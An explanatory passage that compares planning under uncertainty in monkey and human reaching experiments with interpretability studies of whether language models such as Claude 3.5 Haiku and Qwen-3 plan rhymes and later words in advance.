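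On average, the monkeys favoured one target of each pair by 75 to 25. An observer who knew this would have 0.81 bits of uncertainty about which reach a monkey would plan first, but the brain activity on any one trial showed almost no trace of the alternative. This supports the view that the monkey makes one plan and sometimes revises it. *Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex* reports a similar pattern in two other monkeys, whose brain activity during free choices usually indicated a quick, unwavering decision and sometimes a change of mind.

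Dekleva and colleagues acknowledge that their monkeys may have made only one plan at a time because the task was easy. The monkeys did not have to remember the targets and were under little time pressure. Long training might also teach the premotor cortex to hold two plans at once.

Some evidence of graded activity comes from other tasks. In *Uncertainty leads to persistent effects on reach representations in dorsal premotor cortex* (Dekleva, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2016), monkeys reached towards targets whose position they could only estimate from noisy information. According to the published review of that paper, greater uncertainty led to more activity in premotor cells tuned to directions the monkey did not choose. The primary motor cortex, which is more directly involved in moving the arm, showed no such increase.

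Coallier, Michelet and Kalaska (2015), in *Dorsal premotor cortex*, had monkeys reach for whichever of two targets matched the main colour of a checkerboard. They varied the evidence for each target by changing the proportions of the two colours from trial to trial. The premotor cells first reflected the evidence for both choices, and then a competition between them.

These findings come closer to showing a distribution, because the activity depends on how uncertain the monkey is. However, if a monkey changes its plan more often when it is uncertain, activity averaged across trials will also spread over more directions. Single-trial recordings during these graded tasks would be a better test.

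### Reaches that start between two targets

When people have to start reaching before they know which of two targets is correct, they often aim between them. Many researchers took this as a sign that the brain prepares a reach to each target and blends the two. But aiming between the targets can also be a single sensible plan, since it brings the hand closer to both and leaves time to correct the movement.

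*Motor planning flexibly optimizes performance under uncertainty about task goals* (Wong and Haith, 2017) distinguished between these explanations by changing how fast people had to move. A slow reach leaves time to turn towards the correct target, but a fast one often doesn't. If people aim between the targets on purpose, they should do so less often when they move fast, which blending gives no reason to expect.

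Sixteen people took part in the first experiment. In the second, ten people saw the targets only when the signal to move sounded, and had to start within 400 milliseconds. The table shows how often each kind of reach succeeded and how often people aimed between the targets.

| Experiment and initial speed (metres per second) | Success when aiming between | Success when aiming at one target | Share of reaches aimed between |
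|---|---|---|---|
| First, 0.20–0.30 | 74.5% | 48.3% | 75.6% |
| First, 0.40–0.50 | 34.9% | 44.7% | 15.7% |
| Second, 0.28–0.30 | 55% | 27% | 57% |
| Second, 0.36–0.38 | 27% | 40% | 31% |

In both experiments, people aimed between the targets more often at the speeds where doing so worked better. Hurrying people in the second experiment did not significantly change how often they reached between the targets, and if anything they did so less. If blending were an automatic first response that people override when they have time, hurrying them should have produced more of these reaches.

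In *Grip force when reaching with target uncertainty provides evidence for motor optimization*, Nashed, Diamond and colleagues (2017) had people reach while holding an object. A robotic device pulled the object sideways, so that people had to grip it hard to reach either side target but only lightly to move down the middle. If a reach to either side needs a grip of 10 newtons and a reach down the middle needs 2, someone who averages the two side plans should move down the middle with a grip of 10, while someone with a single plan for the middle should use 2. Nashed and colleagues found evidence for the single plan. Alhussein and Smith (2021), in *Motor planning under uncertainty*, reached the same conclusion using other manipulations.

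These results show that a person can take several possible targets into account without preparing several actions. She is uncertain about the world, but she has one plan, which is to aim for the middle and turn when she sees which target is correct. The diner who waited to see the sky before picking a restaurant had the same kind of plan.

People did not always use the better strategy, though. At the slow speeds in the first experiment, always aiming between the targets would have succeeded 74.5% of the time, while their actual mixture of strategies succeeded about 68% of the time. Some of this mixture came from differences between people, since three of the 16 never aimed between the targets. But most individuals also varied from one reach to the next at the same speed. We can describe each of them by a policy that favours the more successful strategy, but that doesn't mean they prepared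 both kinds of reach every time.

### What would count as a plan in a language model?

Some AI systems are designed to keep several candidate actions in play. MuZero, a program that learns to play games, simulates many sequences of moves before each turn, counts how often its search visits each move, and plays the most visited one. Under the search reading, these counts are weights because they are present together in one decision, differ in strength, and determine the action.

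*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) tested how much MuZero's search reveals about its later moves in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Another network, which saw only the puzzle and MuZero's current move, predicted all of the next five moves correctly 40% of the time. When it could also see the sequence of moves that MuZero's search visited most, it succeeded 87% of the time. The remaining errors could occur even if the network read that sequence perfectly, because MuZero searches again at every turn and may change its plan.

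A language model has no search of this kind built in. Every language model does have a next-token distribution, from which we can calculate how likely the model is to end a poem with "rabbit". But this probability doesn't show that anything inside the model represents "rabbit" in advance. Similarly, a walker who tosses a coin at every corner has a definite probability of reaching the station, even if she has never thought about going there.

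*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for an internal plan. The model must internally represent a later word, and that representation must cause the model to write it (forward planning). The same representation must also lead the model to write earlier words that make the later one fit (backward planning). Predicting the later word from the model's internal activity is not enough to show that the model plans. For example, a model writing 0, 2, 4, 6 doesn't need to plan, even though its output is easy to predict many numbers ahead.

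In their simplest test, Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 family of open models unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is going to write "accountant" should write "an" first, although "a" is more common. The models with up to 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

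The larger models had features for the planned word. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that responds to a particular concept. Switching off features such as the one for "accountant" made models that had correctly written "an" do so less often. Strengthening these features where a model had wrongly written "a" made it choose "an" much more often. This is good evidence that one later word can shape the word before it, but it doesn't show that the model was considering several professions.

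### Candidate rhymes in Claude

The best-known evidence that a language model keeps several candidates active comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Jacopin (2026) explains in *Planning or Improvisation?* that features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

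When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit", which TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes as its next top choice. The middle of the line changed too. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) quotes the new version as "His hunger was a powerful habit", without the comparison that had led up to "rabbit". The researchers could also add a candidate by injecting the features for a word they chose. In a sample of 25 poems, this made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time.

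Averaging over trials can't explain the two candidates, because both were active in a single run on a single prompt. The changes to the line also show that the candidates affected what the model wrote. I think this supports the view that the model keeps a list of candidates, perhaps in order of preference. To support a distribution, the researchers would also need to show that the strength of each word's features follows the probability that the model will end the line with that word. Switching a candidate off or adding a new one doesn't test this. Even in Claude, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that their tools may have missed some features, or that the model doesn't always plan.

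### Do other models plan their rhymes?

Maar and colleagues looked for similar planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They measured how a model's average internal activity differed between lines with one rhyme, such as "-ing", and lines with another, such as "-ight". They added this difference to the model's activity at the end of a new first line. In most models, this made the second line end with the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymes correctly. It could also change the words before the rhyme. For example, one model originally followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but after the change it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

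Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal, even in models with a billion parameters. Altering a model's record of a couplet's first line changes the rhyme, but that alone doesn't establish planning. A model that chose the rhyme only at the last moment would also depend on the first line to choose it. The case for planning depends on whether the intended rhyme affects the words before it.

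To measure this, Maar and colleagues took second lines that the models had written, removed the first line and the final rhyming word, and had the same model fill in the missing word. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. This suggests that the models had chosen the earlier words to fit the rhyme, but the shared subject of the two lines could also explain the result. A line that follows one about a bird's wing is likely to be about birds, which makes "sing" a natural ending even if the model never planned it.

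Hanna and Ameisen ran a different test on Qwen-3 models. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for another. The larger models then ended on the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, compared with a normal success rate of about 60%. Next, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word and had each model complete the line with the same change to its features still in place. The models produced the new rhyme about equally often whether they had written the rest of the line with or without the change. The change therefore affected the ending but did not make the earlier words suit it better.

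In most of the couplets studied, the model began the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, it retrieved the rhyme sound from the first line. In a few cases, a feature for a particular word became active slightly earlier, such as one for "night" before the model wrote "in the night". These models seem to plan at most a phrase ahead.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that being able to read information from a model's activity doesn't prove that the model uses it. In the largest model Ma and Rui tested from each of the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, a simple classifier could predict the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. They then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the second line to the other rhyme 63% of the time at the most effective layer. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B,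 it had almost no effect, though replacing the activity at the last word of the first line did.

Only Gemma-3-27B moved the rhyme to the line break and used it from there. The estimate of 63% comes from five pairs of prompts and has a confidence interval from 48% to 78%, but the contrast with the other models is clear. The result supports the idea that the model plans partially, choosing the rhyme's sound before the word. The experiment doesn't show that the model considered two rhymes at once, since Ma and Rui replaced one rhyme with another.

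Jacopin tested still smaller models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In one version of Gemma 2, injecting the word "around" at the line break made it the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples. But the injection didn't reliably change the line's last word, which often kept the original rhyme, as in "Around the beach he soon found out".

Jacopin also replaced all of Gemma 2's activity at the line break with activity from a poem that was identical except for the last word of its third line. The fourth line switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the replacement. This difference could easily be chance. The test was sensitive enough to detect a rate of 1.4%, and it's stronger evidence than the injections because it didn't depend on finding the right features. Jacopin describes the plan as "not recovered" in these models and doesn't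 claim to have refuted the finding about Claude, a model he takes to be at least a hundred times larger.

Size is probably part of the explanation, since Hanna and Ameisen found more planning in larger Qwen-3 models. It can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice the size of Gemma-3-27B and didn't use the rhyme at the line break. None of these experiments tested the largest models now in use.

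### When does the ending become certain?

A researcher can also measure how uncertainty about the ending falls as a model writes. She stops the text after each token, lets the model finish it many times, and calculates the entropy of the endings. This entropy can't rise on average, but it may fall steadily or all at once. If the ending starts with 1 bit of uncertainty, 20 tokens might each remove 0.05 bits, or one token might remove the whole bit.

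The branching factor that Yang and colleagues used to study fine-tuned models measures uncertainty about the next token, so it doesn't distinguish these cases. Some of that uncertainty is only about wording. An even choice between "so" and "therefore" has an entropy of 1 bit, although it may make no difference to the answer.

The studies of articles and rhymes suggest that a few tokens can reduce uncertainty much more than the rest, though they measure the reduction only indirectly. Suppose a model would write "accountant" 70% of the time and "bookkeeper" 30% of the time. The uncertainty about the noun is 0.88 bits. If the model always uses the right article, that uncertainty falls to zero once it writes "an" or "a". In couplets, the Qwen-3 models retrieved the rhyme only near the end of the line, so the earlier words probably did little to narrow the choice of rhyme.

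When a model continues ordinary text, even less of what it will write may be fixed in advance. Ma and Rui trained classifiers to predict later tokens from a model's internal activity while it continued passages from a large collection of general text. The classifiers predicted the token eight positions ahead no better than a guess based on how common each token is. They did much better on the couplets, where the rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break. This fits the idea that models represent a distant word mainly when the task requires it, although a simple classifier could miss a plan stored in a more complicated form.

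However, a fall in uncertainty doesn't by itself show that the model had a plan. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of ending a line on "rabbit" and a 40% chance of ending it on "habit", which is 0.97 bits of uncertainty. It writes "His hunger was", which suits both endings, so the uncertainty stays at 0.97 bits for three words. If the fourth word is "like", the line will end on "rabbit", and if it is "a", on "habit", so the uncertainty falls to zero either way.

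A model could produce this pattern with or without planning. It might write "like" because comparisons are common in poems, with "rabbit" becoming a candidate only later, or because "rabbit" was already a strong candidate. Researchers can tell these cases apart by suppressing "rabbit" before the fourth word, which would make the model write "like" less often only if it was planning. Claude did write "like" less often under this test.

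Even a model that plans its rhyme need not have settled on "rabbit" before it starts the line. Language models usually draw each token at random from their next-token distribution, so the model's state at the line break can't determine a draw made four words later. Both candidates could remain active until the model draws "like" or "a", which would then settle how the line ends.
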